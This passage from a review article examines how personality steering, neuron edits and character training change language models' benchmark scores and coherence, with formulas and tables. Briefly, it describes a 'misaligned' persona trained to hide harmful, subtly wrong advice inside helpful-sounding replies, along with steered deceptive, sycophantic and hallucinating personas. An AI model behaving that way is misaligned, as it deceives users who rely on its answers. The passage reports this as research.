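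Publishing the share of replies with no readable number would help separate these explanations, as would running one group's edited model through the other's test. This should be feasible, since Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, compared several personality-steering studies with conflicting results and judged only two replicable, including the one by Deng and colleagues.

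### A sparser edit

Zheng and colleagues suspected that most of the neurons NPTI changes have little to do with personality. They designed DPN-LE to pick far fewer, in four steps:

1. Give the model 1,000 questions, each once with a description of a high-trait person and once with a description of a low-trait person. Record every neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt.
2. For each neuron, compute the mean difference $s$ between the two conditions and divide it by the neuron's typical spread. The result is the *effect size* $d = s/\sigma$, known as Cohen's $d$. Keep neurons with $|d| > 0.8$.
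3. Of these, keep only neurons whose difference $|s|$ is in the top 0.5%.
4. While the model writes, add $\gamma s$ to each selected neuron to raise the trait, or subtract it to lower the trait.

They apply this in layers 12 to 31, where high-trait and low-trait activations form separate clusters. About 70 neurons per layer qualify, for a total of about 1,400 per trait.

The effect-size rule barely changes which neurons are selected. In layer 12, 40.5% of all neurons pass it for openness. It removes only 1–4% of the neurons in the top 0.5% by magnitude. DPN-LE therefore in effect edits the neurons with the largest mean differences, and neither rule depends on whether those neurons also take part in arithmetic.

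A weighted version multiplies each change by a factor between 0.75 and 1, which can only weaken the edit. Neurons with larger effect sizes get larger factors. The next table shows the changes in score for both versions at strength 0.8, and the strength at which each trait was strongest with the unweighted version.

| Edit | Strength for highest trait score | GSM8K | GSM8K, weighted | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, weighted |
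|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 0.8 | −15.6 | −8.5 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| Low openness | 1.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −9.1 | −7.3 |
| High conscientiousness | 1.0 | −5.4 | −6.1 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Low conscientiousness | 1.2 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −8.8 | −5.5 |
| High extraversion | 0.8 | −6.0 | −4.2 | −11.8 | −8.4 |
| Low extraversion | 1.2 | −13.2 | −17.9 | −8.7 | −6.6 |
| High agreeableness | 1.2 | −5.8 | −5.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
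| Low agreeableness | 1.5 | +1.1 | +0.4 | −8.0 | −5.3 |
| High neuroticism | 0.8 | −18.8 | −11.4 | −13.5 | −9.3 |
| Low neuroticism | 1.3 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.3 | −4.6 |
| *Mean, high-trait edits* | | −10.3 | −7.1 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| *Mean, low-trait edits* | | −5.1 | −5.9 | −8.2 | −5.9 |

Averaged over all ten edits, GSM8K scores drop by 28.4 points with NPTI and 7.7 with unweighted DPN-LE. But unweighted DPN-LE lowers scores on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, more than NPTI does in both editing directions. When Zheng and colleagues discuss these losses, they compare NPTI only with weighted DPN-LE, which has an advantage of about one point or less on TriviaQA.

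### How much of the saving comes from a weaker edit

Zheng and colleagues report an average trait score of 9.11 out of 10 for DPN-LE, close to NPTI's 9.43. But they reached 9.11 by using the best strength for each edit, between 0.8 and 1.5. They ran all the capability tests at 0.8, where the average trait score is 8.02, or 7.84 for the weighted version.

These scores understate the relative difference between the edits, because each score adds the ratings for a trait's high and low edits, and a model that ignored both would still get about 6. Unedited Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.99. NPTI therefore raised the score by 3.4 points, and the DPN-LE edit used in the capability tests raised it by 2.0, about three-fifths as much. In the same evaluation, the model scored 8.69 when it was just told "you are an extraverted person", or the equivalent for the other traits.

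Three of the ten edits partly avoid this problem. For high openness, high extraversion and high neuroticism, DPN-LE's trait score is highest at 0.8, the strength used in the capability tests. On these edits, DPN-LE loses an average of 13.5 points on GSM8K, compared with 19.9 for NPTI. Its loss is therefore about a third smaller than NPTI's, whereas across all ten edits it is nearly three-quarters smaller on average. On TriviaQA, DPN-LE loses more than NPTI, 9.4 points against 6.1. These figures still don't compare the two methods at matched trait expression, because the published scores combine the high and low edits of each trait.

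Another problem is that Zheng and colleagues took NPTI's trait score from Deng and colleagues but measured its capability losses themselves. The two groups got very different arithmetic results with NPTI, so their runs may have differed in trait expression too.

### Why low-trait edits might cost more

NPTI's low-trait edits reduce arithmetic performance two and a half times as much as its high-trait edits. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a language model is normally in a "positive state", so raising a trait amplifies established patterns while lowering it suppresses them. This explanation needs a small change for neuroticism, since an unedited chat model is already calm. The results for all five traits in both NPTI columns of the first table fit the idea that edits away from the model's default do more harm to performance.

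DPN-LE doesn't fit the idea that edits away from a model's default personality do more damage. For openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, edits towards the default lower arithmetic scores more than edits away from it. On average, high-trait edits lower scores by 10.3 points and low-trait edits by 5.1, and the weighted version has the same order with a smaller gap. DPN-LE provides a cleaner test than NPTI in one respect, because its two edits for a trait use the same neurons and the same vector, with only the sign reversed.

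The explanation remains possible, because at a strength of 0.8 the low-trait edits were probably further from their full effect than the high-trait edits. Low-trait edits needed strengths of 1.0 to 1.5 to reach their highest trait scores, whereas high-trait edits needed 0.8 to 1.2. Even so, the low-trait edits reduced TriviaQA performance slightly more at 0.8. The evidence for the explanation, however, comes from NPTI, where the two directions also boost different neurons by different amounts.

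### Three edits with little measured loss

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier at every layer to recognise whether the model was answering as a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable person. During generation, the editing program checks each layer for each new token. If the classifier doesn't already detect the target trait, the program shifts the activation $R$ by

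$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(\hat p) - b - w^\top R}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias for that trait, $\hat p$ is the probability it should give and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the logit function. This is the shortest move that makes the classifier's probability equal to $\hat p$, so an activation that is already close to the target barely changes.

On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score fell from 64.75% to between 63.15% and 63.54%, and Llama 2 7B Chat's did not fall. Other methods caused larger losses. MEND, the weight-editing technique that Mao and colleagues had used, lowered Llama 3.1's score by about 5.5 points, and IKE, which puts examples in the prompt, lowered it by more than 4.

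However, the edit had little opportunity to do damage. It acts only while the model generates, not on the question's tokens, and an MMLU answer is a single letter, so the edit can affect only one prediction. Ju and colleagues didn't test worked solutions, where it would act on every token. The edit also changed traits unevenly. In a hard test where the prompt asked for one trait and the edit aimed at another, the base version of Llama 3.1 showed the target trait in 44% of replies on average, but in only 3% when the change was from neurotic to agreeable.

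Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, tested a system in which the model predicts how strongly to steer each trait before each reply, using a coefficient between −2 and +2. The system ignores coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds the remaining trait vectors, multiplied by their coefficients, to the residual stream. Three models' MMLU scores changed by at most one point, but they also report that the predicted coefficients on MMLU were near zero, so the models answered with almost no steering. The paper's high trait score, 9.60 out of 10, comes from a different component, which steers with fixed vectors, and they give no MMLU result for it.

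This result is still useful to a developer who can run the extra prediction step, since an edit that is switched off during an exam can't lower the exam score. But it doesn't show whether a model that has to stay in character while helping with homework would lose capability. The system was more active on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It raised the "dependable" trait there, and scores rose by 2 to 3 points in two models and stayed the same in the third. However, the dependable vector hardly changes behaviour, moving trait expression only from 93.5 to 93.7 out of 100 at a coefficient of 1.

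*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) kept the edit active throughout. The method adds a trait vector at two layers. One is fixed for each trait and is the layer where a tiny push most changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts. The method chooses the other for each prompt and gives it a fifth of the total weight. The capability tests used strength 4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6 for Ministral-8B and Gemma-3-4B, from a range of 4 to 12. On situational questions like those of Deng and colleagues, Llama's scores under the high and low edits differed by about 2.1 points on a five-point scale, close to the gap for DPN-LE at strength 0.8 and well below NPTI's 3.4.

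Bhandari and colleagues conclude that steering preserves reasoning and knowledge, though scores fall slightly in their tests. Averaged over the ten edits, MMLU drops by 0.9 points for Llama, 2.0 for Ministral and 1.0 for Gemma. The losses on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, are 2.2, 3.9 and 2.6 points. Some edits cause much larger losses. For example, steering Ministral toward high neuroticism lowered its ARC score by 9 points.

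The sample was too small to tell whether these losses are real. Bhandari and colleagues mention 500 ARC questions, which would allow scores in steps of 0.2 points. But every Llama score is a multiple of 2, which suggests 50 questions, and the other two models' scores are all whole numbers, which suggests 100. With 50 questions and a score of 84%, the margin of error for the difference between two scores, treated as unpaired, is 14 points. Most of the Llama scores on MMLU fit a test of 218 questions, with a margin of almost 9 points. Of the 30 edits, 23 lowered the ARC score and only 3 raised it, which hints at a real loss. This is weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would give, because all ten edits of a model share the same questions and baseline.

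### Whether multiple-choice testing explains the disagreement

None of these three groups tested a task that requires the model to write out a long solution. The largest losses were on GSM8K and BBH, which test multi-step reasoning. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the same edits that ruined arithmetic did only moderate damage to short answers. So the choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement.

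Test format can't explain all of the differences in loss between studies. Deng and colleagues used GSM8K with nominally the same edit, and scores fell by at most 4.1 points. Their largest loss was on a multiple-choice test, CommonsenseQA, where editing for high neuroticism lowered the score by 7 points. Multiple-choice questions can evidently reveal damage if the edit is strong enough. In the studies that found little loss, the edit was nearly off, could affect only one prediction, or was fairly mild and measured with a test too small to detect its effect.

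A direct check would be to run NPTI at strength 1.4 on MMLU, scored by the most probable letter, and Ju and colleagues' edit on GSM8K. None of the groups ran either test, so the low-loss results remain untested for models that must calculate or plan while in character.

Model size may also matter. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effects on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion and almost indistinguishable from noise at 14 billion. If that pattern holds in other model families, larger models could lose less capability than Llama-3-8B did. But the pattern depends on a single model at the top of the range, and they did not check whether the edit changed that model's personality as much as it changed the smaller models' personalities.

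## Fluency, coherence and instruction following under steering

Tests such as GSM8K and MMLU grade only the final answer, but steering can also damage the rest of the reply. The reply can lose fluency, drift away from the question, or ignore instructions about format and length. Researchers often combine two or more of these failures in a single "coherence" score, which makes their results harder to interpret.

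### Three ways for a reply to fail

The most obvious failure is broken language. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be humorous and asked it how to recycle household items. Without steering, it made jokes but also gave usable advice, such as taking batteries to a collection point. When they added a humour vector at strength 2, the reply soon became a long run of the word "like" with scraps of phrases in between. A judge model scored this reply 2.2 out of 100 for coherence but 68.8 for humour. A developer who looked only at trait expression could therefore choose a setting at which the model can't write coherently. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls such text "degenerate" and warns that automatic classifiers can mistake it for successful steering. Replies that never end,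 like those Raj excluded, are also a failure of this kind.

A reply can also be *fluent but off the task*. Izawa and colleagues gave the same model a defeatist persona, which they call "loser", and asked what to tell a team after missing a deadline. With only the persona prompt, the model suggested blaming unexpected complications, a poor excuse that still answered the question. With steering at strength 2.5, it wrote mostly grammatical sentences about cosmic alignment and the pointlessness of trying, and offered only one partly usable excuse. The judge gave this reply 95.8 for the trait and 37.1 for coherence. This kind of failure can have almost no effect on fluency scores. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues found that one learned steering method lowered relevance by 0.48 points but fluency by only 0.07, both on scales from 0 to 2.

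Long texts drift even without steering. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) compares ways of making long stories follow a planned course on the Beaufort wind scale. A judge, counting both narrative drift and broken language, flagged 50% of the unsteered passages as degenerate, compared with 44% with prompting and 65% with a fixed steering vector. Drift was common under every method, so the unsteered stories are needed as a baseline to avoid blaming steering for all of the damage. Incoherent language increased most with the fixed vector.

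The third failure is *ignoring formatting instructions*. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, told models to reason through a multiple-choice question and then tag the final answer. Some replies had no valid tag, so the scoring program marked them wrong regardless of their reasoning.

Some instructions are probably easier to disrupt than others. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares prompts with and without a persona, adding the same one to three checkable requirements to both. The persona reduced compliance most for requirements that affect the whole body of the reply, such as required or forbidden words and length limits, and for fixed closing phrases. The persona came from a prompt, so adopting a new manner can reduce compliance even when activations are not edited directly.

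Scoring fluency and prompt adherence separately makes it easier to tell which one has failed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses judge prompts for Big Five traits with one score for fluency and another for adherence to the prompt. The prompts include sample sentences for calibration, such as "the the market was was going to buy the buy", which gets 15 out of 100 for fluency. Izawa and colleagues instead use a single coherence scale, where 0 is text that isn't valid English, 50 is a confused, rambling answer and 100 is an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. A score of 40 on that scale could mean either bad grammar or fluent text that doesn't answer the question.

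### Fifty behaviours and the problem of averaging

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, later retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*, measured coherence and relevance separately for 50 behaviours. The behaviours fall into five categories: personality traits, persona archetypes such as pirates and vegans, public figures such as Marie Curie, misaligned behaviours such as deception, and style, such as capital letters. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with mean-difference vectors, each computed from 200 examples in the standard set-up. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

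Bas and Novak found that mean coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, one of them a larger GPT model. They conclude that steered models often drift from the question and produce the steered behaviour instead.

These averages are hard to apply to any particular edit, because Bas and Novak tried steering coefficients from 1 to 20 and report coherence "across all trials" without specifying which coefficients the averages include. Coherence and relevance approached zero at the highest coefficients, while trait expression peaked at low to moderate ones, so there would be no reason to use the upper part of the range. If half the trials had a coherence of 88 and the other half a coherence of 10, the mean would be 49, even though half the trials left the text intact. Bas and Novak also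 varied the number of examples behind each vector. For the vegan persona, vectors from fewer examples reached their best trait expression at lower coefficients, so the averages may include weak vectors as well as excessive coefficients.

The trait scores may come from well-chosen steering coefficients, and the coherence scores from the full range. Steered personality traits averaged 90.8 for trait expression, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. Such a high average is unlikely if it includes many settings at which trait expression had already collapsed. If the two sets of scores do cover different coefficients, a reader can't conclude that steering personality to a trait score of 90.8 lowers coherence by 39 points.

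Steering worked worst for public figures. Text quality fell at low coefficients, and the trait score reached only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Persona archetypes also scored lower with steering than with prompting (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered. This is a plausible explanation for the poor impersonation, but a weaker one for the decline in text quality. In the coefficient sweep, expression of personality traits peaked at a lower level than expression of archetypes and style, and started to fall at lower coefficients. Personality edits, which character developers would want most often, therefore have a narrower range of useful strengths.

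Inspecting the vector can't replace testing several steering strengths. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with trait expression (r = −0.05).

### Losses at a product's default strength

Sprejer and colleagues avoided the averaging problem by testing only the default strength of Auto Steer, a commercial tool made by Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a description of a behaviour, such as "be funny", and generates examples with and without that behaviour. It then uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into many *features*, of which only a few are active at a time. Auto Steer finds the features that distinguish the two sets of examples and chooses new values for them.

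The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Each model answered every question under four conditions for each behaviour, producing 9,576 replies per model. The models had to reason in writing before answering, so the edit could affect many tokens. GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
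|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no edit | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no edit | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, prompt and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points in the smaller model and 12.1 in the larger one. Sprejer and colleagues emphasise slightly bigger losses, 19.9 and 13.5, because they compare Auto Steer with prompting. They attribute the damage to the steering method rather than the behaviours, since prompting for the same behaviours didn't lower accuracy. That comparison isn't conclusive on its own, because prompting also produced less of the behaviour. The combined condition on the 8B model is better evidence. It produced more of the behaviour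 than Auto Steer alone but lost less accuracy, so the amount of behaviour can't explain the loss.

Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Steering the 8B model to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive left accuracy at about 61%. With 171 questions, the unpaired margin of error is about 10 points, so these three edits may not have reduced accuracy at all. Steering it to be humorous left accuracy at 32.2% and coherence at 1.4. Accuracy was lowest, at 24.7%, when the model was steered to be "educational and accessible", although that style seems well suited to exam questions. On the 70B model, accuracy was 62.0% after the educational edit and much lower, at 36.3%, after the motivational edit.

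The 24.7% score looks like guessing, but missing answer tags may explain part of it. Missing tags also make it harder to assess Sprejer and colleagues' claim that a loss of coherence predicts a loss of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 30–35% for replies with a coherence near 1 to 70–90% for replies with a coherence of 5. But the correlation across individual replies was only about 0.3, and some of it arises because incoherent replies tend to lack tags and therefore score zero. Hard questions could also contribute, if models write less coherently about problems they can't solve.

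Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, so a weaker setting might keep much of the behaviour with less degradation. They suggest that the default may also have been relatively stronger for the 8B model, which would make the larger model look more robust than it is. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a smaller trial of Auto Steer with 10 goals and 30 prompts, also found that prompting worked best overall and that steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points.

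### A collapse that standard tests missed

Izawa and colleagues studied how coherence changes with steering strength in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used six personas: humorous, passionate, loser, evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. When they amplified a trait, coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply than when they suppressed it.

MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucinating, even at steering strengths where the text was incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths. *Perplexity*, which measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, had no clear relation to coherence in Qwen. Repetition may be one reason, because a run of "like, like, like" is easy to predict once it has started.

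A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a steered model can still write coherently. The same applies to the small MMLU losses that Ju et al., Feng et al. and Bhandari et al. found after personality edits. However, some of the contrast in Izawa et al.'s results may come from their sampling settings. They scored coherence on text sampled at a temperature of 1, but for MMLU and IFEval the model always chose its most probable token. Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, and a steered model may recover from it less well than an unsteered one. Measuring coherence without random sampling would show how much this affects the results.

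Izawa and colleagues also checked their judge against three people, who agreed with it on 91.7% of coherence comparisons. The comparisons were easy because each paired a reply scoring above 80 with one scoring between 10 and 30. The human raters noticed that incoherent replies often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. Some of the measured loss of coherence may therefore be a change in style that a developer of an excitable character would accept.

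### Finding the heads that carry style

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the usual residual-stream vector contains a lot besides the trait, and they looked for where the trait first enters the stream.

Each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens through several *heads* that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. The second part, the *MLP*, contains the neurons. The search for the relevant heads has four steps:

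1. Have the model answer 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair asking for the persona and the other for a neutral manner. Average the activations over each reply and take the mean difference. Do this separately for the inputs and outputs of every attention part and every MLP.
2. Compare the direction of the resulting vectors across layers. In the residual stream, the direction changes gradually at first, turns sharply after one attention part (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stays almost constant.
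3. Steer the output of each part on its own. Trait expression rises strongly at the attention parts identified in step 2 and hardly at all at the MLPs.
4. Within that attention part, score each head $i$ by how much it contributes to the persona vector:

$$s_i = \left\langle f(o_i)W_i,\; f(A) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the mean difference from step 1, $o_i$ is the head's output, $W_i$ is the matrix that writes this output into the stream, and $A$ is the combined output of all the heads. Since $A$ is the sum of the heads' contributions, the scores add up to the squared length of $f(A)$, and each score is the head's share of that total. A head that writes against the persona has a negative score.

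In each model, three heads stood out with high scores for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them *style modulation heads*. For hallucination in Qwen, however, the steering experiments used three heads in layer 19 instead.

They then tested whether Qwen needs these high-scoring heads to adopt a persona by prompting it to act out each persona and setting the heads' outputs to zero, starting in layer 20 and continuing in other layers. This sharply reduced trait expression, whereas removing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, and IFEval scores didn't fall when they removed the heads in layers 20 and 15. Ordinary fluent writing evidently doesn't depend much on the heads that carry style.

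### Trait expression against coherence

Izawa and colleagues compared steering sites by raising the steering strength at each one and plotting trait expression against coherence. They summarised each curve by the average trait score that steering could achieve while coherence stayed at 80 or above, which is close to a comparison at matched coherence. They published upper and lower estimates, and the table gives the lower one for the three personality-related personas, with a neutral prompt and steering towards the trait.

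| Steering site | Qwen, humorous | Qwen, passionate | Qwen, loser | Llama, humorous | Llama, passionate | Llama, loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 10.7 | 90.0 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 83.4 | 10.9 |
| Residual stream after attention | 12.4 | 92.2 | 8.5 | 20.1 | 90.5 | 20.5 |
| Output of all heads | 13.3 | 91.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 78.1 | 24.9 |
| Three style heads | 40.8 | 92.8 | 9.5 | 47.1 | 93.1 | 23.2 |
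| Style heads and opposing heads | 12.4 | 86.0 | 5.9 | 10.7 | 53.7 | 16.9 |

Steering only the style heads helped most with humour, where it allowed at least twice as much trait expression as steering any other site. For the passionate persona, almost every site worked well, so there was little room for improvement. The loser persona was weak at every site by the lower estimate. Its upper estimate for the style heads in Llama is 53.8, more than twice the lower one, so the exact values are not very reliable. Across all six personas and both directions of steering, the style heads had the best upper estimate in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

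The advantage of steering heads doesn't extend to every ability. When Izawa and colleagues amplified the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did.

### Where the coherence loss comes from

Izawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of site matters because the residual stream mixes the trait with unrelated information. The mathematics suggests a slightly different reading. Steering a head means adding $\alpha f(o_i)$ to its output, which the matrix $W_i$ then writes into the stream. For a set $S$ of heads, the total change to the stream is

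$$\alpha \sum_{i \in S} f(o_i)W_i$$

This is a fixed vector times a strength, as in ordinary activation steering. Adding the same vector to the residual stream just after attention would have the same effect in these two models. The sites differ mainly in what the vector contains. The usual residual-stream vector contains the contributions of the three heads and of everything else up to that point.

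The coherence loss therefore seems to come largely from those other contributions. They can include any systematic difference between replies to the two kinds of prompt, such as length, layout or subject matter. Raising the strength amplifies all these differences. Even the other heads in the same attention part do harm, because steering with the output of all heads allowed much less humour than steering with three. Adding the opposing heads also made results worse. They cancel part of the trait, so the same trait expression needs a higher strength, which also amplifies whatever doesn't cancel.

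A direct test would be to subtract the three heads' contribution from the usual vector and steer with the remainder. If the remainder lowered coherence without producing much of the trait, developers could remove it from the vector and keep steering the residual stream as before. Coherence still collapsed when Izawa and colleagues steered the three heads hard enough, however, so some damage seems to come from pushing the style signal itself beyond its normal range.

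The pattern may also be specific to small models with this design. Izawa and colleagues found style heads in Gemma-3-12B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only part of its network for each token, but in both models the heads were spread over several layers. In Gemma, coherence didn't fall even at the steering strength that gave the highest trait score. In the larger Qwen model, the loss of coherence depended on which layer they steered.

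## Capability after personality training that changes the weights

Mao and colleagues were among the first to try changing a model's personality by editing its weights. They used MEND, a fact-editing technique that takes one question and the desired answer, then computes a small weight change that makes that answer more likely. For example, they wanted a model to reply like an extravert, or like someone prone to depression, when asked for its opinion of the town of Arras.

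After Llama 2 7B Chat was edited with one fact-editing method, 29.8% of its coherent replies showed the target trait. Guessing among the three possible traits would have given about 33%, and a plain prompt reached 68.5%. SERAC, another fact-editing method, produced no fluent text, so its replies couldn't be scored. But both methods beat prompting on a different measure, the probability that the edited model gives to prewritten replies in the target style. A developer who relied on that measure would have chosen a method that damaged the model's writing.

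Developers now usually train on thousands of replies about many topics instead of correcting one opinion at a time. AI companies call this *character training*. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the online textbook *RLHF Book*, describes it as applying existing training methods to the manner of a reply, and notes that public research had barely explored it by mid-2026.

### How character training works

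Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the procedure. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and remorseful ones, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona takes three stages:

1. **Write a constitution.** This is a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's list includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
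2. **Train on preference pairs.** A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in view. The student, which is the model to be edited, answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the teacher's reply more probable and the student's own reply less probable.
3. **Train on self-reflection.** The student from stage 2 writes 10,000 texts about its own character, such as letters or encyclopedia-style biographies, and 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on these. A nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

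Stage 2 uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the original model. Maiya and colleagues add a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities too far from the original ones, which should also limit damage to other abilities.

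DPO rewards every consistent difference between the two replies, whether or not it relates to personality. Here the replies come from different models, so they probably also differ in length, vocabulary and accuracy. The student can learn some of those differences along with the persona.

Stages 2 and 3 each produce a LoRA adapter of rank 64, and Maiya and colleagues merge the two into one.

### Benchmark scores for three personas

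Maiya and colleagues tested three of the 11 personas on five multiple-choice tests. The "flourishing" persona is candid and puts humanity's welfare first, the "loving" persona is gentle and supportive, and the "misaligned" persona hides harmful advice in helpful-sounding replies. In WinoGrande, the model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to, and in HellaSwag it must pick the sensible continuation of a passage. The table shows how scores changed from the original model, in percentage points.

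| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama, misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
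| Gemma, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma, misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

The two benign personas also caused notable losses, although Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona did. With each benign persona, Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, where the unpaired 95% margin is about 3 points. Llama's scores fell on all five tests with both. Most of those drops were small, but the ones on HellaSwag exceeded that test's margin of 1.4 points.

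Llama's MMLU losses may also be real, although they look like noise next to the published standard error of 3.3 points. That standard error would fit a test of about 200 questions, but the full test has about 14,000, which would give a standard error of about 0.4 points. The evaluation software may have averaged the standard errors of the 57 subjects instead of combining them. If so, a fall of 3.3 points is far too large to be noise.

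The two benign personas also changed each model similarly. Both raised Qwen's WinoGrande score by more than 10 points and lowered its TruthfulQA score by about 7, and both raised Gemma's HellaSwag score by 5 or 6. It's hard to see why a gentle persona would make a model better at resolving references, which WinoGrande tests, and even the misaligned Qwen gained 7.7 points on it. The cause is more likely something the personas share, such as the teacher's style or the training procedure. Maiya and colleagues didn't train a control adapter, which would be needed to show how much of each change comes from the persona.

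The misaligned persona's constitution calls for plausible but misleading information, so its training data included subtly wrong answers. Maiya and colleagues suggest that its low scores may be the intended result. Qwen's scores support this. Its misaligned version lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than 1 on MMLU, so most of its knowledge must have survived. Llama lost heavily on both, which could mean either that it gives wrong answers on a wider range of questions or that it lost knowledge. Giving the original Llama the same constitution as a prompt would help distinguish these explanations, because a prompt can't erase knowledge from the weights.

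All five tests compare the probabilities of fixed options, so they can't rule out the damage to long solutions that Zheng and colleagues found after neuron edits. The tests also didn't include the impulsive persona that Maiya and colleagues trained, which jumps to conclusions and seems more likely to fail at arithmetic than a loving one.

A judge model compared the coherence of written replies and preferred the character-trained model's reply to a prompted model's in 89% of cases for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. It also preferred the full procedure to stage 2 alone in 75–88% of cases, so training on self-reflection seems to improve coherence. But these comparisons are between edited models, so they don't show whether the trained models write as coherently as the originals. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the training replies and may favour its own style.

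### Big Five adapters and a neutral control

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) adapted this procedure to the Big Five personality traits. For each of six models, they trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each trait, plus a control. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Their main change was to have the teacher write both replies in each preference pair, one showing the target trait and one to be rejected. Both replies then share the teacher's vocabulary and general habits, so DPO trains the model on fewer irrelevant differences. In their tests, this separated the traits better and made the adapters for raising and lowering a trait point in more nearly opposite directions. It should also reduce side effects on capability, but they describe a benefit only for traits.

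All ten adapters changed their target trait in Llama 3.1 8B. Baines and colleagues report that the adapters, applied as trained, did so "without much (or often any) negative impact on capabilities". Scaling the adapters up lowered MMLU scores, though less in larger models.

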